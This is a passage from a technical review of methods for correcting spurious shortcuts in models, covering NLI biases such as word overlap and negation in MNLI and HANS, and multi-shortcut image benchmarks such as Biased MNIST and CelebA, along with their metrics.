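MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) is a widely used dataset with about 393,000 training pairs. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses to fit a premise and a label, and their habits left clues to the label. Zhou and Bansal (2020) note in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* that workers tend to use words such as "not" in contradictions and to keep most of the premise's words in entailments.

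| Bias | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis alone | A man is playing guitar for a crowd. | The man is alone. | Contradiction | "Alone" suggests contradiction |
| Word overlap | The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not entailment | Shared words suggest entailment |
| Negation | A recorded menu will provide information on how to obtain these lists. | Recorded menus do not provide any information at this time. | Contradiction | "Not" suggests contradiction |
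| Sentence length | A boy in a red coat is running along the beach. | A boy is running. | Entailment | A short hypothesis suggests entailment |

The guitar and beach pairs are made-up examples. The length cue works if writers often shorten a premise to get an entailment and add details to get a neutral sentence. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) lists "alone" among the ten words that most strongly predict contradiction in SNLI, an older NLI dataset.

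These cues help predict the label even without the rest of the pair. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the hypotheses alone, and it chose the correct MNLI label 60.4% of the time. A model given only sentence lengths reached 41.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

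The actor pair is typical of HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Half of the pairs are entailments, so random guessing gets 50% right. In *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022), Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on MNLI. It got 98.5% of the entailed HANS pairs right but only 29.3% of the others, because it predicted entailment for most pairs.

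### Training against a bias-only model

A common correction starts with a weak model whose only input is the biased cue. Liu and colleagues used three of these bias-only models. One received the hypothesis, another received measures of word overlap, and the third received sentence lengths. They trained the hypothesis and length models themselves and took the overlap model's predictions from earlier research by Clark and colleagues. They kept each bias-only model fixed while training the main model, BERT, on MNLI, then tested the main model by itself.

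In reweighting, each training pair gets the weight $1 - b$, where $b$ is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. If word overlap alone makes the correct label 90% likely, the pair gets a weight of 0.1, but if it makes that label only 10% likely, the weight is 0.9. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs whose labels are hard to predict from word overlap.

A product of experts instead multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales them to add up to one:

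$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Here $p$ and $b$ are the main and bias-only models' probabilities for all the labels. Suppose the bias-only model gives entailment 80% and the other two labels 10% each, while the main model gives all three labels equal probability. The combined prediction is 80% entailment. If entailment is correct, the loss is small and the main model learns little from the pair. If the correct label is contradiction, the main model must give it about 82% to raise the combined probability to 50%.

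Both methods correct only for cues that the bias-only model can pick up. A pair that gets a high weight because its word overlap is misleading may still have a "not" in the hypothesis that helps the model guess the label.

The result also depends on whether the bias-only model's confidence is accurate. Take a task with two labels and a cue that is right 90% of the time. If the bias-only model is 90% confident, the pairs where the cue is right have a total weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the pairs where it is wrong have the same total, so the cue no longer predicts the label. If the bias-only model is 99% confident, the totals are 0.009 and 0.099, and the cue is wrong in 92% of the weighted data. The main model then learns to predict the opposite label from the one the cue indicates. A product of experts has the same problem, because the main model has to offset the excess confidence.

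With NLI's three labels, reweighting can leave some of the bias in place even when the confidence is accurate. If a cue is right 80% of the time and its errors are split evenly between the other labels, it is still right in 47% of the weighted data, well above the one-third expected by chance.

Correcting one bias can go wrong in three ways. The correction may not transfer, leaving errors tied to another bias about as common as before. It may do harm by making those errors more common. It may also over-correct, so that the targeted bias now pushes predictions in the opposite direction.

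### Three biases, seven tests

Liu and colleagues tested each corrected model on seven sets of difficult pairs. In two sets, the hypothesis suggests the wrong label. One of these was chosen with a classifier and the other by surface patterns. A third set contains pairs with misleading words across both sentences. The other four are HANS, a test of synonyms and antonyms, a test that swaps premise and hypothesis, and a test with sentences of mismatched lengths. The table gives the change in accuracy from standard training, in points, with each correction's own tests in bold. RW stands for reweighting and PoE for product of experts.

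| Test | Standard (%) | Overlap, RW | Overlap, PoE | Hypothesis, RW | Hypothesis, PoE | Length, RW | Length, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis clues (classifier) | 72.2 | −1.3 | −0.8 | **+0.4** | **−0.4** | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Hypothesis clues (patterns) | 73.9 | −3.3 | −3.8 | **+0.8** | **−0.9** | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| HANS | 63.8 | **+5.4** | **+7.2** | +1.9 | 0.0 | −6.9 | −4.3 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.7 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
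| Synonyms and antonyms | 85.6 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | **+0.4** | **+0.5** |
| Four other NLI datasets | 58.0 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −3.2 | −2.6 |

Only the overlap correction clearly improved accuracy on its own test. Liu and colleagues write that all three biases responded to correction, but the product of experts meant to correct the hypothesis bias lowered accuracy on both tests of hypothesis clues, and the other changes on the targeted tests were under one point.

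The seven tests include 34 comparisons in which the correction did not target the test. Accuracy changed by less than a point in 18 of them, rose by at least a point in eight and fell by at least a point in eight. The largest losses were bigger than the largest gains.

Some of these changes are probably noise. Each value is the median of three training runs, reported without a measure of spread. The pattern-based test has about 370 pairs, so a drop of 3.8 points is 14 pairs. HANS is much larger, but results on it vary between runs of the same method. Rajaee and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.7 points for BERT. The length correction's losses of 6.9 and 4.3 points on HANS are much larger than that, and they occurred with both methods.

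These losses may mean that BERT relied more on word overlap after the length correction. If accuracy on entailed HANS pairs stayed at 98.5%, reweighting must have lowered accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from about 29% to 15%. But Liu and colleagues report only the combined HANS score, and MNLI accuracy also fell by about three points, so BERT may have become worse at the task in general.

### Combining the corrections

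Liu and colleagues tried three ways to correct all three biases in one system. In the first, they multiplied the weights from the three bias-only models. In the second, they put all three models into one product of experts. In the third, they trained three reweighted networks separately and combined their predictions.

| Test | Weights multiplied | One product of experts | Three networks combined |
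|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis clues (classifier) | −0.3 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Hypothesis clues (patterns) | −2.2 | −3.5 | 0.0 |
| HANS | −9.2 | −2.3 | +8.7 |
| Misleading words | 0.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | +1.2 | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Swapped sentences | −0.3 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| Length mismatch | +0.4 | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| Four other NLI datasets | −0.9 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| MNLI | +0.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 |

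Multiplying the weights lowered HANS accuracy to 54.6%, worse than any single correction, even though one of the three bias-only models targeted word overlap. This may be because multiplication exaggerates differences between pairs. If all three bias-only models assign a probability of 20% to a pair's correct label, the pair's weight is 0.8³ = 0.51. If they all assign 60%, the weight is 0.4³ = 0.06. The ratio is 8 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for a single model. If the biases overlap, multiplication also corrects for the same evidence several times.

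Combining separately trained networks avoided most of these problems and raised HANS accuracy to 72.5%. Part of this gain could come from using three networks instead of one. Liu and colleagues did not report results for three standard-trained BERTs combined in the same way, so this can't be ruled out. But when they combined three copies of RoBERTa-large, a stronger variant of BERT, HANS accuracy fell slightly, so combining networks doesn't always help on this test.

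More varied training data did less harm than most of the bias-only corrections. Liu and colleagues paraphrased hypotheses by translating them into German and back, then added the paraphrases to the training data. This raised HANS accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered accuracy on no difficult test by more than 0.1 points. They also trained RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa, on four NLI datasets together, about 1.35 million pairs. Its HANS accuracy was 77.0%, up from 72.0% when trained on MNLI alone, and its accuracy did not fall on any other difficult test.

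### Word meanings and word overlap

Zhou and Bansal looked for ways to correct a bias without naming it in advance. They studied contradiction words, such as "not" and "never", and word overlap. They used BiLSTMs, an older network design that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. For each bias, they built a balanced test from MNLI and measured accuracy on its hard half, where the cue points to the wrong label.

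One method tried to remove label information from the network's representations of individual words. A small added network predicted the label from each word, and training changed the word representations to make it fail. All three versions of the method raised hard-half accuracy for contradiction words from 45.3% to between 46.4% and 49.5%, but lowered it for word overlap from 58.5% to between 54.5% and 56.2%. MNLI accuracy also fell by two to three points, so the overlap losses may partly reflect a weaker network.

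Zhou and Bansal attribute the difference to where each cue is found. A single word such as "not" can suggest contradiction, while word overlap depends on comparing the two sentences. Even if no individual word is associated with a label, the network can still detect which words appear in both sentences.

Their other method trained a second network that ignored word order, then pushed the main network to use information that this network did not capture. Both biases are visible without word order, and hard-half accuracy improved for both:

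| Hard half of the test | Standard training (%) | With the second network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction words | 45.7 | 56.3 |
| Word overlap | 59.4 | 69.3 |

MNLI accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but the overall scores on the balanced overlap test imply that accuracy on the test's easy half fell from about 93% to 81%. The network therefore also got some examples wrong that it had previously answered correctly by relying on overlap.

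Training against one form of a bias can fail to help with another form of the same bias. Zhou and Bansal added 500 artificial training pairs whose hypotheses ended in irrelevant phrases with negative words, such as "and false is not true". Hard-half accuracy rose from 38.7% to 65.8% on similar artificial pairs but stayed at 45.7% on natural sentences with contradiction words. With 50,000 artificial pairs, accuracy on the natural sentences reached only 47.1%.

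### A hidden bias in controlled tasks

MNLI may contain biases that nobody has identified, which makes it hard to tell what a model relies on after a known bias is corrected. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, therefore built six datasets, each with one bias that the correction targeted and another that it ignored. Three use number sequences and three use sentences. In the lexical task, BERT has to tell synonyms such as "sickness" and "illness" from antonyms. The targeted bias is a single word, "like" for one label and "love" for the other. The ignored bias is an opening phrase about belief, which is the same in both sentences of an entailed pair and different in other pairs.

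They measured how often predictions followed each cue on data where the cues were independent of the label and of each other. A rate of 50% means that the cue has no overall influence. Standard-trained networks followed the targeted cue 85% to 99% of the time, and reweighting and product of experts reduced this to between 47% and 50%.

They also tested confidence regularisation, which makes a standard-trained network's predictions less certain on biased examples and then trains a new network on them. If the original prediction is 95% certain and the bias-only model gives the correct label a 90% probability, the new target is about 57%.

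| Task | Accuracy without either cue (%) | Hidden cue, standard | Hidden cue, reweighting | Hidden cue, product of experts | Hidden cue, confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 94.5 | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Compare two sums | 83.0 | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Test divisibility | 49.9 | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 67.6 | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
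| "And" and "or" statements | 100.0 | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Resolve a pronoun | 50.2 | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

The accuracies are for standard training. After correction, predictions followed the hidden cue more often in all 12 tests of reweighting and product of experts, and in three of six tests of confidence regularisation. Harm was therefore much more common here than in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The design makes harm more likely because each dataset has a second strong cue that the correction does not address.

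A network that has not learned the task has little to rely on except the cues. BERT did no better than guessing on divisibility and pronouns when both cues were absent, and after reweighting or product of experts, its predictions followed the hidden cue almost every time. The switch also happened on a task BERT had learned. It solved every "and" and "or" statement when there were no cues, yet after reweighting it followed the hidden cue in 90% of cases.

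These values count predictions, so they can't show whether the model gave the hidden cue more weight or only relied less on the targeted one. Before correction, the targeted cue decided most answers and could have outweighed the hidden cue.

Ravichander and colleagues also ran tests without the hidden bias, which left only one shortcut to correct. Correcting it still did not teach BERT the hardest tasks. Accuracy stayed near 50% for divisibility and between 50% and 53% for pronouns.

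### Over-correction and low word overlap

Over-correction was rare in the controlled tasks. Predictions clearly went against the targeted cue in only one of the 18 tests with two biases. In that test, on the synonym task, confidence regularisation lowered the share of predictions that followed the cue from 0.902 to 0.418, where 0.5 is neutral. In the other 17 tests, the share was never more than 0.03 below 0.5.

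A model can become much more accurate on pairs where the cue misleads mainly by changing how often it chooses a label, without understanding the task much better. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT with a product of experts, using a very small version of BERT as the weak model. Accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS more than doubled, from 29.3% to 62.2%, but accuracy on the entailed half fell from 98.5% to 71.6%, so overall accuracy rose by only three points. BERT labeled about 85% of the pairs as entailment before the correction and 55% afterwards. The correction made BERT less accurate on entailed pairs, but it was not an over-correction, because BERT still chose entailment slightly more often than it should.

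Rajaee and colleagues got a better balance by continuing to train BERT on examples that a simple word-based model had never learned or had learned and then forgotten. Accuracy was 55.9% on non-entailed HANS pairs and 91.8% on entailed ones, or 73.8% overall. Removing the non-entailed pairs with full word overlap from this extra training made little difference, so the gain did not depend on training examples that resembled HANS.

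HANS tests only sentence pairs with high word overlap. A model may also assume that a pair with few words in common is not an entailment. "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", although they share no words. On SNLI pairs where less than a fifth of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise, BERT got 96.7% of non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of entailed ones.

Rajaee and colleagues tried the product of experts, the extra training and simply training for longer. None of the three reduced this reverse bias in BERT or RoBERTa, even though the first two had improved accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs. Correcting the link between high overlap and entailment did not also correct the link between low overlap and non-entailment.

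### The bias remains in the features

Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether corrected networks still contain information about the bias they were trained to ignore. They trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features to predict, for example, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken sequence of words from the premise. They scored the classifier by compression, which compares the number of bits needed to record the answers with and without the features. Higher compression means the information is easier to extract.

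This sequence cue on MNLI became easier to extract as compression rose from 1.9 in BERT before fine-tuning to 3.2 after standard fine-tuning and between 3.9 and 4.7 after eight different corrections. The corrected networks nevertheless answered more of the relevant non-entailed HANS pairs correctly, up to 57.6% compared with 6.5% for standard training. A stronger version of the same correction also made the cue easier to extract.

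In six of seven combinations of bias and dataset, the networks whose predictions improved most tended to be those whose bias was easiest to extract. The correlations in these six ranged from 0.29 to 0.76, though each is based on only six to eight models. The exception was negation on MNLI, where the corrections sometimes failed to improve accuracy but still made the cue easier to extract. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) likewise reports that every correction it tested on MNLI, except its own, made several biases easier to extract.

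These results do not show that the networks still use the cue, since a network may need to recognise overlap to discount it. Mendelson and Belinkov note that more extractable information isn't necessarily bad. But the cue remains available, so if a correction changes only how the network uses its features, later training, including another correction, could undo it by making the cue useful again.

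### Twelve kinds of rewriting

If nobody knows which bias matters, another option is to cover many at once. Alavi trained NLI models on MNLI with 12 families of automatic rewrites and tested them on HANS. Some models trained on all 12 families, and others only on those a selection method picked.

| Rewrites used in training | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 59.0 |
| Chosen by a trained adversary | 62.3 |
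| Chosen by their effect on the model's score | 62.4 |
| Chosen by analysing the model's mistakes | 62.8 |
| All 12 families | 64.7 |

Using everything beat the best selection by 1.9 points. The error analysis had confirmed only features of writing style, so it may have missed what makes HANS hard. The result favours broad coverage when the selection method is unreliable, but the advantage is small compared with the variation others have found between training runs. A HANS score also can't show whether the rewrites affected hypothesis clues, negation or length. The gain over standard training was 5.7 points, similar to the 5.4 and 7.2 points that Liu and colleagues got by targeting word overlap directly, but the baselines differ, so the comparison is rough.

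### How far the results apply to large language models

Apart from Alavi's experiment, these results date from 2020 to 2023, and most come from BERT or similar networks fine-tuned on labelled pairs. They do not directly show how a much larger model behaves when it answers from a prompt. Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT did not favour either label when they posed NLI as a fill-in-the-blank question without fine-tuning, but a few training examples were enough to make it favour entailment. A model that has never trained on MNLI may therefore not have the same bias.

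Stronger models also score higher without any correction. In Liu and colleagues' tests, standard training gave a HANS accuracy of 63.8% for BERT-base and 80.0% for RoBERTa-large, a larger difference than any correction produced. But better pretraining doesn't necessarily prevent the whac-a-mole effect. Ravichander and colleagues repeated their controlled experiments with DeBERTa-large, a newer model than BERT, and report that their conclusions still held. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) examined social biases rather than NLI cues in ten language models and found that reducing one bias frequently made others worse.

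## Benchmarks with several spurious attributes

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset plus the metric used to rank methods on it. Several datasets contain more than one shortcut, but papers often score methods on them with averages. These averages can improve even when correcting one shortcut leads to more errors tied to another.

To detect the whac-a-mole effect, a benchmark has to meet four conditions:

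- The model uses at least two shortcuts, either from the start or once the first is gone. One of Alavi's networks learned the grating only after training covered the stronger shortcuts.
- The test data have a label for each shortcut, or researchers can edit each one separately.
- The test set contains enough examples of every flip group.
- The results give accuracy for each flip group, next to the same figures for standard training.

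Collected datasets often have no examples of some groups. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, used the ISIC collection of skin images for detecting cancer. Coloured patches appear next to the lesion in 8,349 of its 17,881 benign images and in none of its 2,513 malignant ones. To test models on malignant lesions with patches, they had to add the patches digitally. A second shortcut increases the number of groups and makes the rarest ones even rarer.

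### How averages hide the effect

In the invented bird example used earlier, covering the background lowered accuracy from 92% to 80% where only the watermark misleads. Most summaries of the same results improve:

| Measure | Standard training (%) | Background covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the watermark misleads | 92 | 80 |
| Worst group | 40 | 78 |
| Average, all four flip groups equal in size | 80.3 | 87.8 |
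| Average, training mix | 98.1 | 96.1 |

For both models, the worst group is the images where both shortcuts mislead. In the balanced average, the 38-point gain on those images outweighs the 12-point loss elsewhere. The average on the training mix falls, but that usually happens when a model stops using a helpful shortcut, so the drop isn't evidence that the model relies more on the watermark.

Papers also report bias-conflicting accuracy, the accuracy on all examples where a given shortcut misleads, whatever the other shortcuts do. For the watermark, it rises from 66% to 79% if the test groups are equal in size, but falls from 89.4% to 79.9% if they have the same proportions as the training data. The same two models can therefore seem to show the effect on one test set and not on another.

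### Digits with two or seven cues

Many multi-shortcut datasets start from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) introduced Biased MNIST, which has seven planted cues: the background colour, the digit's colour and position, the type and colour of a texture, and the shape and colour of distracting objects. Each cue has ten possible values, each paired with a different digit. The designer can set the strength of each cue separately. In the test set, each cue matches the digit 10% of the time, as expected by chance.

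A test set like this is unbiased, but it contains almost none of the groups needed to see the effect. If the cues are independent, at least five of the seven mislead in 97% of test images. *Partition-and-Debias* (2023) reports 10,000 test images, so the expected number in which exactly one cue misleads is 0.06. A model could fail on every such image without changing its score.

*BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) introduced FB-Biased-MNIST, which has two cues, the background colour and the digit colour. In the test set, each cue again matches the digit 10% of the time. If the two colours are independent, both mislead in 81% of test images and only one misleads in 18%. With these proportions, average accuracy in the bird example would rise from about 50% to 80%, and the loss on images where only the watermark misleads would not show in the average.

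Adding a second colour cue sharply reduced accuracy. When the background colour was the only colour cue and matched the digit in 99% of training images, standard training reached 90.8% on the unbiased test. With two colours that each matched in 99% of images, it reached 25.5%. If the colours were independent, both would be wrong in only one training image in 10,000, or about six of MNIST's 60,000, leaving few examples that encourage the network to learn the digit's shape.

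Cues of equal strength can also hide a method's weakness. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) points out that each of the seven cues in Biased MNIST matched the label 70% of the time. Its own dataset, Multi-Color MNIST, uses two background colours, one a stronger cue than the other. LfF gives extra weight to training examples on which a biased model does poorly. It had scored best on Biased MNIST, but on Multi-Color MNIST it found only the stronger cue.

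Scores on datasets with similar names are not always comparable. *Partition-and-Debias* lists seven cues for Biased MNIST, with the digit's size and an added letter replacing the background colour and distracting shapes. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) uses a different set of seven in its Multi-Bias MNIST, including items of clothing and Japanese characters.

### Faces and everyday photographs

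CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, so researchers can choose which one to predict and which to treat as shortcuts. Khani and Liang predicted lipstick and gave the network hair colour as a shortcut. Le and colleagues predicted blond hair, with lipstick as one of six possible shortcuts. Sarridis and colleagues predicted gender, with lipstick and heavy makeup as the shortcuts.

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, built a similar task from COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions and object labels. They took each person's gender from words in the captions and used two types of object as shortcuts, those linked to sports and the outdoors and those found in kitchens and other indoor scenes. *Partition-and-Debias* uses face images from IMDB to classify people as young or old, with gender and glasses as shortcuts.

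| Dataset | Task | Shortcuts | Origin | Link to the label in training | Flip groups | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | Digit | Seven cues | Planted | Adjustable, 70% in one comparison | 128 | Unbiased accuracy |
| FB-Biased-MNIST | Digit | Background and digit colour | Planted | 90%, 95% or 99% | 4 | Unbiased accuracy |
| CelebA, gender | Gender | Lipstick, heavy makeup | Natural | Lipstick on 80.6% of women and 0.6% of men, makeup on 66.3% and 0.3% | 4 | Unbiased and bias-conflicting accuracy |
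| CelebA, hair | Blond or not | Gender, beard, makeup, lipstick, youth, pale skin | Natural | Varies, for example 23.9% of women and 2.1% of men are blond | 64 | Accuracy by group, one attribute at a time |
| COCO | Gender | Sports and kitchen objects | Natural | As found in the photographs | 4 | Unbiased and bias-conflicting accuracy |

UrbanCars is better suited to detecting the effect than most of these benchmarks because it has only four flip groups and published gaps for each misleading combination. ImageNet-W tests only one shortcut, the watermark.

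A method that scores well on one benchmark may not score well on another, even when there is only one shortcut. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* compared published worst-group accuracies and found only a mild correlation between methods' results on Waterbirds and CelebA. The correlation between results on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image dataset, was negative.

### Several backgrounds are still one attribute

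*Spawrious* (2023) is a set of 152,064 generated images of four dog breeds on different backgrounds. In its one-to-one splits, each breed appears with one background. In its many-to-many splits, a group of breeds appears with a group of backgrounds, and the test data reverse the pairing. Both types of split have easy, medium and hard versions.

Suppose bulldogs and dachshunds appear in deserts and jungles during training, while labradors and corgis appear on beaches and in snow. A desert background narrows the answer to two breeds but does not distinguish between them, so a model still has to learn something about the dogs. When the test set swaps the backgrounds between the two pairs, a desert indicates the wrong pair.

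This is harder than a one-to-one link, but the only shortcut is still the background. Each image has one background, so an image can't combine a desert that suggests one breed with a beach that suggests another. Randomising backgrounds also corrects for every background at once. The whac-a-mole effect requires two cues that can suggest different classes in the same image, such as a background and a watermark.

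Some papers blur this difference in their wording. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* describes many-to-many correlations as links between groups of classes and groups of spurious attributes, where each background counts as an attribute. It scores Spawrious mainly by average accuracy, to match earlier work, and states that there are no known earlier worst-group results. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that the official code for the many-to-many splits differs from the published description.

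The same caution applies to Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, who study shortcuts in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Their "three spurious attributes" are red, blue and green backgrounds. Their four main tasks also have one attribute each:

| Predicted number | Attribute | Values in training |
|---|---|---|
| Age from a face | Race | 5 |
| Temperature from a sky photograph | Camera | 47 |
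| Poverty index from a satellite image | Country | 20 |
| Running time of a program | Programming language | 13 |

These tasks measure average and worst-case prediction error, but they can't show whether correcting for the camera makes a model rely more on something else. A regression benchmark with two separate shortcuts might detect an increase in reliance on one of them that is too small to change a classifier's answer. In a comparison with matched training data, Xu and colleagues found that classifiers mostly either succeeded or failed on unusual combinations of colour and label, whereas regression errors grew gradually with distance from the usual range.

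### Scaled Bias Amplification

Dwivedi and colleagues propose a metric called Scaled Bias Amplification (SBA) to correct faults in an older one, multi-attribute bias amplification (MABA). For each combination of attribute values, such as lipstick with heavy makeup, MABA compares how often a label occurs with the combination in the training data to how often the model predicts that label for it in the test data. It then averages the absolute differences over the pairs of label and combination that occur in training more often than chance would predict.

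The comparison is misleading when the test set is balanced and the training set is not. Suppose waterbirds make up 95% of the birds on water in the training set but only 50% in the test set. A perfect classifier predicts "waterbird" for 50% of the test birds on water, a difference of 45 points from training. A classifier that uses only the background predicts it for 100%, a difference of 5 points. Lower MABA scores are supposed to be better, so the classifier that ignores the bird ranks above the perfect one.

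On FB-Biased-MNIST with 99% correlations, standard training scored 14.5 on MABA. GMBM, the method that Dwivedi and colleagues propose, scored 26.7, even though it was far more accurate (74.6% compared with 25.5%).

MABA also gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. On COCO, the rare combinations hid most of the difference between GMBM and standard training. Leaving out combinations with few training examples lowered GMBM's score from 7.88 to 0.73 but barely changed standard training's score of 8.5.

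SBA uses only the test set:

$$\text{SBA} = \frac{1}{|G|\,|M|}\sum_{g,m}\frac{\big|\text{pred}_{g,m}-\text{act}_{g,m}\big|}{\sqrt{n_m+\epsilon}}$$

Here $\text{pred}_{g,m}$ is the share of test examples with attribute combination $m$ that the model assigns to label $g$, and $\text{act}_{g,m}$ is the share that actually have that label. There are $n_m$ test examples with combination $m$, $|G|$ labels and $|M|$ combinations. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

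This corrects the mismatch between training and test data. In the waterbird example, the difference is now zero for the perfect classifier and 50 points for the background classifier. On FB-Biased-MNIST, raising the correlations from 90% to 99% increased SBA from 0.26 to 1.07 for standard training, but only from 0.05 to 0.32 for GMBM.

Dividing by $\sqrt{n_m}$ gives more weight to noisy estimates for rare attributes, although Dwivedi and colleagues intend the weights to stop those estimates from dominating the score. Chance variation in a share is also roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. A combination with 25 examples therefore has about ten times as much chance variation as one with 2,500, and SBA gives it ten times the weight.

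The division also makes SBA depend on the size of the test set. The score halves if the test set has four times as many images and the error rates stay the same, so values from different datasets are not comparable. The published values seem to use percentages, because the formula can't exceed 0.2 with proportions and ten digits if every combination occurs in the test set.

SBA can also rank a more accurate method as worse. On CelebA, standard training scored 0.37 and BAdd, the method that Sarridis and colleagues propose, scored a worse 1.39. But in the same experiments BAdd was more accurate on images with misleading lipstick (93.0% compared with 89.1%) and misleading makeup (91.0% compared with 84.7%). This may be because SBA takes absolute differences, so it counts errors that go against a shortcut as much as errors that follow it. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, because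 SBA compares only total counts.

SBA is also an average, so it can hide the whac-a-mole effect. In the invented bird example with equal groups, covering the background lowers the average difference from 15.3 to 8.8 points, so SBA falls by about 43%. But for images where the background and watermark point to different labels, the difference grows from 1 to 8 points. SBA would have to list the combinations separately to show this increase.

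### Attributes that the model hardly uses

An attribute can be correlated with the label without influencing the model much. Sarridis and colleagues checked seven CelebA attributes using a gender classifier trained in the standard way. Bias-conflicting accuracy was 98.5% for smiling, almost the same as the unbiased accuracy of 98.6%, but only 91.1% for lipstick and 86.7% for heavy makeup. They kept lipstick and makeup for their benchmark. If they had included smiling, a method could have appeared to handle an extra shortcut when there was nothing to correct.

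Le and colleagues kept all six attributes in their hair-colour test. For each attribute, they measured how accurate a model with standard training was on the group with the fewest training images. Accuracy was 48.5% for gender and 42.3% for beards, but 88.2% for youth and 87.1% for pale skin, close to the overall accuracy of about 90%. Results for youth and pale skin are therefore weak evidence of whether a method removes shortcuts, although they could still show that a correction has made the model start relying on those attributes.

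Checking accuracy only on the group with the fewest training images can miss a drop in another group. After GroupDRO training with gender labels, accuracy on the smallest of the four groups defined by youth and hair colour rose from 88.2% to 89.8%, but the lowest accuracy among the four fell from 88.2% to 85.7%.

Checking attributes one at a time has limits too. Alavi's networks seemed to ignore a shortcut when other shortcuts could outweigh it. Conversely, in collected data, an attribute may look important only because it often appears with another one.

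### Shortcuts that occur together

For example, among 10,000 men in CelebA, about 60 wear lipstick and 30 wear heavy makeup. If most of the 30 also wear lipstick, there are hardly any images in which makeup misleads but lipstick doesn't. The low accuracy for makeup could then come partly from lipstick, and a separate result for each flip group would be based on very few images. Exact edits would avoid this, but makeup in a photograph is much harder to edit than a planted watermark.

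Correcting one shortcut can also help with another when the two attributes are correlated. In Le and colleagues' test, GroupDRO used only gender labels, but accuracy on the smallest group for beards rose from 42.3% to 86.0%. They attribute such improvements to the strong correlation between gender and beards, since balancing the data for one partly balances it for the other.

Correlation between shortcuts can have the opposite effect when a correction removes only the cue. In the linear example where the background and watermark always matched, randomising the background doubled the watermark's weight. UrbanCars and Alavi's image sets keep their shortcuts independent given the label, so they are well suited to detecting loss of support but may understate how often weight increase occurs in natural data. A dataset with planted shortcuts and an adjustable correlation between them could test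 both effects, provided its test set still contained every flip group.

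## Methods that target several shortcuts at once

Correcting one shortcut can leave a model dependent on another, so several research groups have built methods that target many shortcuts at once. The methods differ mainly in the information they require. Some require a label for every shortcut on every training image, some require only that the kinds of shortcut be specified in advance, and a few use only the images and their class labels.

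### Balancing every group

If every shortcut is labeled, the simplest approach is to balance the data across all groups, but the rarest groups shrink quickly as the number of shortcuts grows. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, whose 4,795 training images include 56 of waterbirds on land. If 10% of those 56 also had a misleading watermark, about six images would have both a misleading background and a misleading watermark.

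If $k$ independent shortcuts each agree with the label in a share $\rho$ of images, all of them mislead in a share $(1-\rho)^k$. For the four shortcuts that Alavi added to photographs of cats and dogs, this share is 0.05⁴, or one image in 160,000, and the training set has only 8,000. GroupDRO works by changing the weight of each group in training, which cannot make up for a group that has no images. It reached 34.4% worst-group accuracy on these images, less than half of what exact edits to all four shortcuts achieved.

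Group labels also allow a method to treat each group's loss as a separate objective. If a training step lowers one group's loss from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises that of an equally sized group from 0.2 to 0.4, the average falls from 0.55 to 0.45 even though the second group's loss has doubled. Multi-objective optimisation looks for steps that lower every loss, until none can fall without another rising. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) apply it to this problem in *Improving robustness to multiple spurious correlations by multi-objective optimization*, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) cites.

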